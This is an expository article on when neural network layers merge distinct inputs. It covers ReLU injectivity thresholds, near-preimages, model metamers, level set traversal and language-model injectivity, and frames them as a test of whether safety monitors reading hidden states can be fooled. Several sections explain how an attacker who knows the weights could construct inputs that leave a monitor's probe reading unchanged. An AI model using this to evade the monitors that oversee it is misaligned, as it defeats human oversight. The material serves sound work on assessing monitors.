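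If every direction activates at least $n$ neurons, different inputs always give different outputs. Suppose inputs $a$ and $b$ give the same output, and let $z = (a+b)/2$ be their midpoint. At least $n$ neurons have a sum of zero or more at $z$. If such a neuron has the same positive output for $a$ and $b$, its sums for them are equal. If it outputs zero for both, neither sum is positive, but their average is not negative, so both are zero. Either way, $w_i \cdot (a-b) = 0$. Any $n$ random rows are linearly independent, so $a - b$ must be zero.

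Counting active neurons is not enough when the weights are not random, because $n$ active neurons with identical rows supply only one equation. The general condition is that, for every input, the rows with non-negative sums span the whole input space. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) proves this for layers without biases.

### Why doubling works by design but not by chance

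The layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has $2n$ neurons and is injective, because subtracting the second half of its output from the first half gives back $x$. For $x = (3,-2)$, the two halves are $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and their difference is $(3,-2)$.

An injective layer without biases needs at least $2n$ neurons. A neuron that is active for $u$ is inactive for $-u$, so the two directions need separate sets of $n$ neurons each. Puthawala and colleagues also showed that the rows of every such layer with exactly $2n$ neurons form opposite pairs, each made up of a row $w$ and a positive multiple of $-w$. For any input, at least one neuron in each pair therefore has a nonnegative pre-activation.

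Random rows do not come in such pairs. Each neuron is active for a given input with probability one half, so a random layer with $2n$ neurons has $n$ active on average, and fewer than $n$ in many directions. The worst direction has far fewer active neurons than average, because it can be chosen using all the weights. A classical result by Thomas Cover implies that some direction usually switches off nearly $2n$ random neurons at once. About half of the other $m - 2n$ neurons are active in that direction, so injectivity requires $(m-2n)/2 \ge n$, or $m \ge 4n$.

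### The threshold for random weights

Puthawala and colleagues proved that, as $n$ grows, a random layer is almost never injective if $m/n$ is at most 3.3 and almost always injective if it is at least 10.5. Paleka and Clum later lowered the upper figure to 9.091 and conjectured that the exact threshold is about 8.34. Injectivity fails when a random subspace meets a certain set. To reach their conjecture, they replaced the probability that the two meet with the average Euler characteristic of their intersection, a number that describes the intersection's shape and is easier to calculate.

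Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, showed that this conjecture was wrong by proving that layers with a ratio above about 7.65 are almost always injective, including those between 7.65 and 8.34, where the conjecture predicted collisions. They also used statistical physics to predict the threshold. If the number of neurons a direction activates is treated as its energy, the direction that activates the fewest is the lowest-energy state of the spherical perceptron, a model that physicists have studied since the 1980s. Using the physicists' replica method, which was not rigorous for this problem, they estimated that the threshold lies between 6.6979 and 6.6982.

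In October 2026, Xie proved that a sharp threshold exists and that the formula from physics determines it. The proof replaces the minimum over directions with a soft minimum, an average that gives more weight to directions with few active neurons. It then shows that the nearly worst directions always occupy enough of the sphere to affect the average. The minimum number of active neurons, divided by $n$, approaches a convex function $e(\alpha)$ of the ratio $\alpha = m/n$, and the threshold is the single ratio at which $e(\alpha) = 1$.

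Exact arithmetic shows that the threshold is at least 4 and below 7. For a closer estimate, Xie evaluated the formula numerically, adding levels of correlation between directions. The values fall from 7.648 with no extra levels to 6.716 with one, 6.700 with two and 6.698 with sixteen. The last digits are numerical results and not part of the proof.

### A layer with 1,000 inputs

For $n = 1{,}000$, a designed layer needs 2,000 neurons and a random one needs about 6,700. The table applies the large-$n$ results to random layers of several widths. The bounds for 4,000 and 10,000 neurons follow from the convexity of $e$ and a threshold of 6.698.

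| Neurons | Active for a typical input | Active in the worst direction | Injective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | almost none | no |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | at most about 600 | no |
| 6,698 | 3,349 | about 1,000 | borderline |
| 7,000 | 3,500 | at least 1,060 | yes, narrowly |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | at least about 1,490 | yes |

A layer of finite size does not switch abruptly from one answer to the other. Replacing one neuron changes the minimum by at most one, and from this Xie derives a limit on how far the minimum strays from its average:

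$$P(\text{off by } k \text{ neurons or more}) \;\le\; 2e^{-2k^2/m}.$$

With 7,000 neurons, the bound on the probability of a deviation of 60 is 0.71, so it does not rule out that a particular layer is not injective. If the average at $n = 1{,}000$ is close to its large-$n$ limit, layers with fewer than about 5,400 neurons are almost certainly not injective. Those with more than about 8,000 almost certainly are, with a failure probability of at most one in 10,000.

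Testing random inputs would not reveal the problem here either. In a layer of 6,698 neurons, the number of neurons active for a random input has a standard deviation of about 41, so a direction with only 1,000 active neurons lies 57 standard deviations below the mean. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such directions, although finding the worst one may be hard.

### Several layers

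If each layer of a network is injective, so is the whole network. Applying the single-layer threshold to every layer would require each to be 6.7 times as wide as the one before, so the third layer would be about 300 times as wide as the input. This is far more than necessary, because the second layer receives only outputs of the first, which are never negative and lie on an $n$-dimensional surface in a much larger space.

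Stojnic (2024), in *Deep ReLU networks*, calculated upper bounds on the width needed when all weights are Gaussian and each layer is as narrow as the calculation allows:

| Layers | Width of the last layer, per input | Growth from the layer before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 8.27 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 10.12 | 1.07 |

After a wide first layer, later layers need little extra width. Xie notes that the method behind the one-layer figure relied on conditions that its equations do not establish by themselves, but Xie's two-level calculation gives the same 6.7004. With suitable weights, a network can be narrower still. Puthawala and colleagues showed that roughly doubling the dimension from the first input to the final output is enough, and that not every layer has to double it.

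### Why trained weights may behave differently

These results probably don't require weights drawn from a bell curve. Maillard and colleagues expect some of them to hold for other independent weights with mean zero and equal variance. But training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. It could produce pairs of opposite rows, which would lower the required width, or many similar rows, which would raise it.

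Training also adds biases. If a layer merges inputs without biases, adding them cannot make it injective over the whole input space, because biases hardly matter for very large inputs. But real inputs are bounded, and Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) point out in *Injectivity of ReLU layers* that a layer can be injective on the data it receives and not elsewhere. For example, if every input coordinate lies between $-5$ and $5$, every neuron in the layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 6)$ stays active, so the layer is injective with only $n$ neurons. A wider range of inputs requires higher biases, and *Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) analyses this relationship for inputs in a ball.

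Behrmann and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose first layer has about 4.5 neurons per pixel, which is too few for a random layer without biases to be injective. The layer's output still uniquely determined some of the test images. This is possible because an injective layer must determine every input uniquely, and digits are a tiny part of the input space.

No known fast test can always tell whether a layer with given weights keeps all inputs apart. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if no neuron has more than two non-zero weights. Checking that two given inputs produce the same output is easy, but showing that no such pair exists may take exponential time. For bounded inputs, Haider and colleagues estimate numerically how low each bias can go before the layer may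 start to merge inputs. If these limits are valid, a layer whose biases all stay above them is injective on that range, but a layer that fails this test may still be injective.

### Near-preimages stretch along small singular values

An injective layer gives different inputs different states, but those states may be too close for a probe to distinguish. We therefore measure the near-preimage of $x$, which is the set of inputs $x'$ with $\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

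Inside one linear region with matrix $A_P$, let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the perpendicular input directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks by its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$. A step with components $c_i$ therefore changes the state by $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i^2}$. Requiring this to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives an ellipsoid that reaches

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_i}$$

from $x$ in direction $v_i$. With singular values 1 and 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01, it reaches 0.01 in one direction and 10 in the other. If a singular value is zero, the direction lies in the null space and the ellipsoid becomes infinitely long.

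The calculation holds only up to the nearest wall of the linear region, and a step of length 10 may cross many walls. For a single injective layer, Freeman and Haider (2025), in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, found a bound that holds across all of them. Let $s$ be the smallest singular value of the active rows in any region. Then for every pair of inputs

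$$\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, s\, \lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

so the near-preimage extends at most $2\varepsilon/s$ from $x$. Their proof again uses the midpoint: for each neuron active there, the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ differ by at least half as much as the sums do. An earlier bound by Puthawala and colleagues had $\sqrt{2m}$ in place of 2, which is about 118 for a layer of 7,000 neurons.

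As with exact preimages, one region is enough to show that $s$ is small, but calculating it exactly may mean examining them all.

A random layer only just wide enough to be injective is likely to have a very small $s$, because barely $n$ rows remain active in its worst direction and nearly square random matrices tend to have a singular value close to zero. Much wider random layers do better. *The Optimal Condition Number for ReLU Function* (Xia and Zhou, 2025) compares the most and the least that a layer can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The ratio is at least $\sqrt{2}$ for every ReLU layer, and random layers without biases approach that minimum as $m/n$ grows.

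### What happens when a distinctive neuron switches off

A small singular value can appear suddenly when the input crosses a wall. Suppose three active neurons have the rows $(1,0)$, $(1,0.002)$ and $(0,1)$, which together give singular values of about 1.41 and 1. The first two neurons respond almost only to the horizontal coordinate, and only the third responds strongly to the vertical one. If the third switches off, the smaller singular value drops from 1 to about 0.0014. With a tolerance of 0.01, the near-preimage's vertical reach grows from 0.01 to about 7, although the two remaining neurons still determine the input exactly.

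Behrmann and colleagues proved a general version. Let $a_k$ be the row of an inactive neuron that lies in the span of the $M$ active rows, and suppose that every active row $a_j$ is only weakly correlated with it:

$$|a_j \cdot a_k| \;\le\; \frac{c\,\lVert a_k \rVert}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Then the smallest non-zero singular value of the active rows is at most $c$. A step of length 1 in the direction of $a_k$ changes each active neuron by at most $c/\sqrt{M}$, and $M$ such changes have a combined length of at most $c$. In the example, $c$ is about 0.0028, twice the actual singular value.

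The effect did not appear in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In the second and fifth layers, the ReLU made the singular values only slightly smaller. The proposed explanation is that enough rows remained active for other neurons to compensate for those that switched off. Over the first five layers together, though, the small singular values shrank considerably while the largest one grew.

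### The trade-off between over- and under-sensitivity

The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, $\kappa$, is 1,000 in the example with singular values 1 and 0.001. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) explains that a large $\kappa$ forces a compromise in an invertible linear map. If the largest singular value is about 1, the map hardly reacts to steps along the weakest direction, so the input can change a lot in that direction while the monitor barely registers it. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 raises the smallest singular value to 1, but then a step of only 0.01 along the strongest direction changes the state by 10.

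A low condition number can also be misleading if it leaves out singular values that are exactly zero. In the narrower CIFAR-10 network that Behrmann and colleagues tested, the condition number improved at the fifth layer, where the rank fell, because that layer completely removed directions that earlier layers had preserved only faintly. An assessor should therefore report the rank along with the singular values.

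How far a state can move without raising an alarm depends on the probe. Suppose a linear probe's weight vector has length 5 and its weighted sum for an input is 1 below the alarm threshold. Any state within $1/5 = 0.2$ of the original also raises no alarm. Along a direction with singular value 0.001, the input could therefore move by $0.2/0.001 = 200$ without raising an alarm, provided it stayed in the same linear region.

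## Testing whether merged inputs differ in meaning: images and sound

A large preimage is harmless if a person would give every input in it the same label. To check this, researchers construct inputs that a network merges with a given picture or sound, then judge what the new inputs look or sound like. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used classifiers that are small by today's standards. In some experiments, the original and constructed inputs share a hidden state, while in others they share only the network's output, so a monitor that reads an earlier layer might still separate them.

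### Turning a 3 into a 6

In 2018, Behrmann and colleagues used the equations and inequalities that define a layer's preimage to turn one handwritten digit into another. Their MNIST classifier had ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They searched the test set for images that activated very few neurons in the first layer and found, among others, a 3. They then chose an image $c$ of a different digit and solved a linear program over all images $x$ with the same first-layer output as the 3:

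$$\text{maximise } c \cdot x, \qquad \text{with } 0 \le x_j \le 1 \text{ for every pixel } j.$$

The product $c \cdot x$ is large when $x$ is bright along the strokes of $c$. When $c$ was a 6, the solution looked like a 6, and when $c$ was a 4, it looked like a 4. Both solutions gave all 100 first-layer neurons exactly the same outputs as the original 3. The later layers' states were identical too, so no monitor of this network's hidden states could have told the three images apart.

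The result proves that a preimage can contain different digits, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose images that activate few neurons, which are the most favourable cases, and showed a few examples without giving a success rate. The layer was also narrow. In the same team's layer of 3,500 neurons, the bounded preimages allowed only imperceptible changes.

### Matching a deep layer from random noise

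The linear program handles one layer. For deeper layers, researchers usually accept an approximate match. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made such matches, called model metamers, for many networks and asked people to identify them. A model metamer is an input synthesised so that its activations at a chosen layer match those of a natural image or sound. The term comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour.

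The researchers first recorded the activations $A$ that a natural image or sound produced at one stage of a network. They then started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert},$$

where $A'$ stands for the activations that the adjusted noise produces. Each metamer took 24,000 steps. Nothing in the procedure favours a result that looks different from the original. If the activations determine what a picture shows, the noise should turn into a recognisable picture of the same thing.

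Gradient descent never reaches an exact match, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions for success. First, the metamer's activations had to match the original's better than chance on two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training examples. Second, the network had to put the metamer in the same class as the original. The correlations were generally close to 1.

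Assessing a monitor would require a stricter test. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, for instance, the difference between the two states is a tenth as long as the original state, and a probe with large weights in the direction of that difference could respond to it. Metamers therefore belong to a near-preimage. An assessor who makes them should report the remaining distance between the states and run the actual probe on both inputs.

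### What people saw and heard

For the image test, Feather and colleagues took 400 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, then clicked on one of 16 icons. For the sound test, participants heard two seconds of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time for images and 0.1% for words. In earlier laboratory sessions, people had identified 89% of natural images and 86% of natural words, and the online participants did about as well or better. The analysis covered 270 people in the image experiments and 120 in the sound experiments, about 20 per experiment.

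Participants easily recognised metamers from early stages, because these closely resembled the originals. Recognition then fell from stage to stage. For all ten standard image networks, recognition was near chance at the latest stages, where many of the metamers looked like noise and participants' answers showed no reliable pattern. Recognition also fell sharply for both speech networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as they had classified the originals.

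The researchers ruled out several explanations for why the metamers were hard to recognise. Four self-supervised networks gave similar results, so labelled training was not the cause. Image networks tend to rely on texture more than shape, but this was not the cause either, because networks trained on pictures with altered textures had metamers that were just as hard to recognise. Differences in how well the activations matched did not predict which metamers people recognised.

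An unrecognisable metamer is weaker evidence of a dangerous blind spot than a 3 that becomes a 6, because its label changes from "bear" to nothing in particular. The equivalent for a safety monitor would be gibberish that produces the same reading as a real request. That might cause a false alarm, but it would not let a harmful request through. A search that starts from noise and doesn't target a second class is unlikely to find the more worrying cases, in which matching inputs belong to different recognisable classes. Feather and colleagues mention related work that searches for such cases by making small changes to an image of one class until its activations, sometimes at an internal layer, match those of an image from another class. In informal tests, people still assigned the two images to different classes.

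### Most of these merges are specific to one network

A classifier has to discard some information. For example, a network that recognises bears should respond similarly to a bear facing left and one facing right. If metamers differed only in such details, other networks trained for the same task should classify them correctly.

Feather and colleagues therefore tested each network's metamers on all the other networks that take the same kind of input. The 28 other image networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised, with a strong correlation across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of speech networks. The researchers concluded that many of the merges are peculiar to a single network and unrelated to the task.

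People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can currently synthesise metamers for an individual brain to find out. The researchers argue that a recognition system doesn't need these peculiarities, mainly because some changes to the networks removed many of them. One such change was adversarial training, which also teaches the network to correctly classify images altered to provoke mistakes. It made metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise. Random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. Even after adversarial training, late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

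Robustness to small alterations is still a poor guide to how much a network merges inputs, so an assessor cannot substitute a good robustness score for a test for merging. Across 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of metamers was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. In another comparison, two modified versions of the same network were about equally robust, but people recognised one version's metamers much more easily.

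An assessor also has to test the exact network that the monitor reads, because a similar network may merge different inputs. Other networks can still do the first round of screening. If they classify a metamer correctly, people probably will too, so the assessor can reserve human judgement for the doubtful cases.

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used the model-specificity of metamers to make them more recognisable. They matched the activations of three or four networks in turn, switching every ten steps. The resulting metamer must produce nearly the same activations as the original in every network in the group, which excludes most inputs that only one of them merges with the original. Networks outside the group classified metamers from layers 80% of the way through the networks with an average accuracy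 of 42%, whereas most earlier experiments had stayed below 20%. Accuracy varied widely across the judging networks, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

The method worked best for groups of convolutional networks. Groups of ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, produced metamers that looked unnatural and that other networks had trouble recognising. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures, but other networks often misclassified them. Some of those errors may reflect weaknesses in the networks classifying the pictures, since Lukas and colleagues note that small changes can mislead a network even when people still recognise the image easily.

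### When the input is a graph

Metamers for graphs show why an assessor needs a source of true labels. A graph neural network computes a state for each node in a set of linked items by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six such architectures on five standard data sets. They kept the links fixed and searched for new node features that would produce nearly the same first-layer activations.

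The networks gave between 82% and 99.9% of the nodes the same label as before, although the new features had a cosine similarity of only 2% to 46% with the originals. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and 100% means they point the same way. For one common architecture on the PubMed data set, similarity was 22% and 99.9% of the labels stayed the same. Xu and colleagues explain this freedom to change the features by the number of input coordinates minus the rank, the same count of dimensions that applies to ReLU layers.

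These figures do not show that the merged inputs differ in meaning, because they measure only similarity, and dissimilar features may still belong to the same class. The researchers measured similarity because a person cannot tell which class a list of node features belongs to by looking at it. They also retrained each architecture on features synthesised with the others and tested it on the original PubMed test set. Accuracy fell, always by less than five percentage points, though they describe some of the losses as dramatic. This suggests that the synthesised features kept much of what a network needs to assign the right label, although the unchanged links may also have helped.

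Xu and colleagues also tried to change the links while keeping the features fixed. The resulting graphs were almost identical to the originals by a standard measure of graph similarity, yet only about 80% of the labels stayed the same. They took this as a sign that the two architectures they tested do not merge graphs with different links. Failing to find such merged graphs is weak evidence that there are none, particularly when the search relies on gradients and each link must be either present or absent.

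### Keeping 1,000 outputs fixed while the picture changes

Other experiments match only the output. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues matched it exactly, using an invertible network. Each of its layers can run backwards, so two different images never have the same full state at any layer. The final state has as many numbers as the image. The classifier uses some of them, $z_s$, as its logits and ignores the rest, $z_n$.

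To construct a new image, the researchers take the logits $z_s$ from one picture and the unused variables $\tilde{z}_n$ from another, and run the network backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n).$$

They call this metameric sampling. Suppose the network turns two-pixel images $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$ and classifies them by the first number alone. The image $(3,1)$ becomes $(4,2)$, and the image $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,-1)$. If we combine the 4 from the first image with the $-1$ from the second and run the network backwards, we get $(1.5, 2.5)$, a new image whose pixel values still add up to 4.

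An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, one for each class. A photograph of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, has about 150,000 numbers, so over 99% of the final state would be unused. In the experiment, the unused variables almost entirely determined what the picture looked like. The new images resembled the second picture, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but all 1,000 logits were exactly the same as for the first.

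The network's accuracy was within the range of ordinary networks of its time. Its top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19, 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

The network still kept the information that the logits lacked. In the version trained on MNIST, a separate classifier given only the unused variables misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits. A monitor that read only the logits would have a blind spot here, but one that read the whole final state could tell the images apart.

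### Two spheres with perfect test accuracy

Jacobsen and colleagues also tried a problem in which a formula gives the true label, so nobody had to judge what a picture shows. They trained a network on 500,000 points in 100 dimensions to classify whether each point was at a distance of 1 or 10 from the origin. The network then classified all of another 100,000 points correctly. Metameric sampling still revealed directions in which any point on the inner sphere could move to the outer sphere without changing the network's answer.

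The researchers built a simpler classifier to show how this can happen. It calculates a point's length from the first 99 of its 100 coordinates. A single coordinate usually accounts for only about 1% of the squared length, so leaving out the last one has almost no effect, and the classifier was perfect on the test data. But if the last coordinate of a typical point on the inner sphere is changed from 0.1 to 9.95, the point moves to the outer sphere and the classifier still places it on the inner one. When the researchers moved the inner points this way, accuracy fell to chance.

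Random test points would almost never reveal the error, because a random point on the outer sphere very rarely has nearly all its length in one coordinate. Trained networks can ignore much more than one coordinate. Jacobsen and colleagues cite an earlier study of the spheres problem in which a network learned to ignore up to 60% of the relevant dimensions and was still almost perfectly accurate.

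The same team also tested ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet network, to check that the effect was not limited to invertible networks. Since ResNet-152 cannot run backwards, they used gradient descent to change one image until its 1,000 logits were close to those of another, with no limit on how far the image could change. Again, pictures with very different content had approximately the same logits. The procedure does not constrain the hidden states, so the result does not show whether a monitor reading the middle layers of ResNet-152 would also confuse the pictures.

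### Moving at right angles to the gradient

Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) fixed even less, only the network's confidence in a single class. Images that give the same confidence form a level set. Confidence is one number, so fixing it normally removes only one of the image's roughly 150,000 dimensions. Their method works for a wide range of image networks.

The gradient $g$ is the direction in which confidence changes fastest, and a small step at right angles to it leaves confidence almost unchanged. Suppose that the source image is a goose and the target is a dog, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the target and the current image. The method removes the part of $\Delta$ that lies along the gradient:

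$$\Delta_\perp = \Delta - \frac{\Delta \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g.$$

If $\Delta = (3,4)$ and $g = (0,1)$, for example, this leaves $(3,0)$. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction and recalculates the gradient. Each step also includes a small correction that raises confidence, because the level set is curved and a straight step would drift off it. The algorithm stops if confidence in "goose" falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

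The researchers used about 1,000 source images with five targets each. They tested normally and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small transformer for images. The first three columns of the table compare the final image with its target, using pixel values from 0 to 1. LPIPS approximates how different two images look to a person, and is 0 for identical images. The other columns give the model's average confidence in the source class for the source image, along the straight line from it to the final image, and across the triangle with the source and two final images as its corners.

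| Network and training | Root-mean-square difference | Largest pixel difference | LPIPS | Source | Line | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

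For the normal ResNet-50, the final image was almost indistinguishable from the original dog photograph, yet the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. Relative to that photograph, the image is an ordinary perturbation-based adversarial example, so on its own it is as much evidence of over-sensitivity as of merging.

The network's confidence in "goose" stayed high along the whole straight line between the goose image and the final image. An ordinary targeted attack does not produce such a connection. The researchers slightly altered 1,000 images so that the network assigned each one to the class of another image, then measured confidence in that class along the straight line from the altered image to the other image. Median confidence fell almost to zero in the middle of the line.

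Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with the source image at the centre and a straight limb extending towards every target they tried. In the normal ResNet-50 there are gaps between the limbs, which is why average confidence over the triangles is only 0.56. Confidence also drops quickly just beyond the final image on a limb. Since there seems to be a limb for almost any picture of another class, they doubt that training a network to separate particular pairs of classes would solve the problem.

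### Robust networks can merge more

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had learned to ignore changes of up to 4/255, or about 0.016, per pixel. Its high-confidence regions extended much further than that and filled more of the triangles, with an average confidence of 0.83.

Part of this difference could arise because the robust network's final images ended up further from their targets, but one test suggests that distance does not explain all of it. When the researchers stopped the algorithm after 200 steps instead of 400, the normal ResNet-50's final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square of 0.052, more than the robust network's 0.029. The normal network's average confidence over the triangles rose to 0.70, still well below the robust network's 0.83.

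The results for DeiT-S are mixed. Adversarial training lowered average confidence over the triangles from 0.68 to 0.59, but it also lowered confidence in the source images. The share of the triangle within 0.3 of the source's confidence rose slightly, from 73% to 76%. The final images also contained visible traces of the source. The effect was clearer on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. In three adversarially trained networks, over 99% of the triangle was within 0.1 of the source's confidence, compared with 81% in a normally trained network.

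Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, but a network can improve on their test and still get worse on level set traversal. They matched thousands of activations, starting from noise, while level set traversal holds one output steady and steers towards a chosen picture. Robust training can itself cause excessive invariance, so a designer may have to trade one kind of failure for the other.

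A linear probe also outputs a single number, so the set of inputs with the same probe score usually has only one dimension fewer than the input space. Level set traversal is therefore more informative about inputs that get the same score from a monitor than about inputs that produce the same internal activations for it to read.

### Would such inputs occur in practice?

To avoid accidental errors, a monitor mostly needs to work on inputs that people really send, and nobody will ever photograph a late-stage metamer. Feather and colleagues point out that networks often make judgements much like people's on natural images and sounds, but depart from them on signals outside that range. Many possible functions agree on natural inputs and differ elsewhere, and nothing in the training data favours the one that matches human perception.

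Some merged inputs, however, are far less strange than noise. The altered digits have permitted pixel values, the invertible network's images look close to photographs, and the final images from level set traversal can be almost identical to real ones. Feather and colleagues also restricted the search in one network, AlexNet, to smoother, more natural-looking images. People recognised these metamers more often, but still much less often than natural images. The activations also tended to match less well, so there was a trade-off between looking natural and sharing a hidden state.

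Excessive invariance can also cause errors on ordinary inputs, without anyone searching for them. Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. An ordinary residual network classified every training image correctly but misclassified 74% of digits without the extra pixel. In a second version, the background texture revealed the digit during training but was random in the test, and the error rate was 88%. Real data rarely contain clues as reliable as these artificial ones, but a monitor could learn a similar shortcut if most of its harmful training examples shared a format or a phrase.

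The objection is also weaker when somebody is searching on purpose. How much weaker depends on which inputs that person can submit. Someone who uploads an image file can choose every pixel, while someone who must hold a printed picture up to a camera has much less control. Text is more restrictive still, because a prompt has to consist of whole tokens. A preimage containing a continuous range of pictures may have no counterpart among the prompts a language model can receive.

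## Checking a language model for collisions

A language model has a fixed vocabulary and accepts a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If the model computed with exact real numbers, it would almost certainly give every prompt its own hidden state. But computers round numbers, so some prompts of a few thousand tokens must share a hidden state. Researchers compared billions of pairs of ordinary prompts at normal precision and found no such collisions.

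### Why exact collisions have probability zero

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the result for the hidden state at the last position of the last layer. $r(s;\theta)$ denotes this state, where $s$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the list of all the model's weights. The researchers fixed two prompts and looked for the weights at which the prompts would collide.

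For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, and its hidden state is just the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token. If each embedding is a single number, the model's weights are two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the tokens collide only if $a = b$. The weights that satisfy this condition form a diagonal line in the plane of all possible weights. A line has no area, so randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing on it.

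The proof for a real model has five steps.

1. The state is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products, exponentials and division by non-zero numbers are all real-analytic, and so is anything built from them. This covers every part of a standard transformer, including attention, the step in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions.

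2. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, the squared distance between their states,
$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2,$$
is therefore real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the space of weights.

3. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, let every layer pass its input on unchanged. The last state is then the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and suitable embeddings and position vectors make the two states different. If the prompts differ only earlier, set one attention head so that the last position takes nearly all its information from the first place where they differ.

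4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets without volume still have no volume together. Weights drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, therefore have probability zero of producing any collision.

5. Training does not move the weights into the collision set. A step of gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. This map can flatten a region of weights into a set without volume only if its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it scales small volumes, is zero there. For the usual training loss of language models, the determinant is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. After each step the weights still have a density, and step 4 applies again.

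The fifth step requires the condition on the determinant. In the tiny model, one update on the loss $(a-b)^2/2$ with a step size of $\eta = 1/2$ would move every starting point onto the diagonal. The update's determinant is $1 - 2\eta$, which is zero at this step size for every choice of weights.

Smoothness matters just as much in the second step. If the tiny model applied a ReLU to its embeddings, the two tokens would collide whenever $a$ and $b$ were both negative, which is true in a quarter of the plane.

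### What the proof assumes

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Hidden states have at least four coordinates, and every block has at least one attention head.
- The activation functions are real-analytic, and the normalisation step adds a small positive constant before it divides.
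- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The choice of training examples at each step does not matter.
- All arithmetic is exact.

Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models and found that all of their activation functions are real-analytic. But Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, both among the 18, are not real-analytic as a whole. They send each token to a few sub-networks selected from a larger number, and a small change in the weights can abruptly switch which ones are selected.

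The third step also relies on position vectors. The proof gives every position its own learned vector, but Llama and Mistral models use rotary encodings, which change how strongly one position attends to another but not the information it receives. Without position vectors, a prompt consisting of one copy of a token collides exactly with a prompt consisting of two copies, whatever the model's weights. Every position starts with the same vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The start-of-text token that such models normally place before a prompt prevents this collision, because the average then mixes two different vectors in proportions that depend on the number of copies. An assessor should check that the monitored system adds this token.

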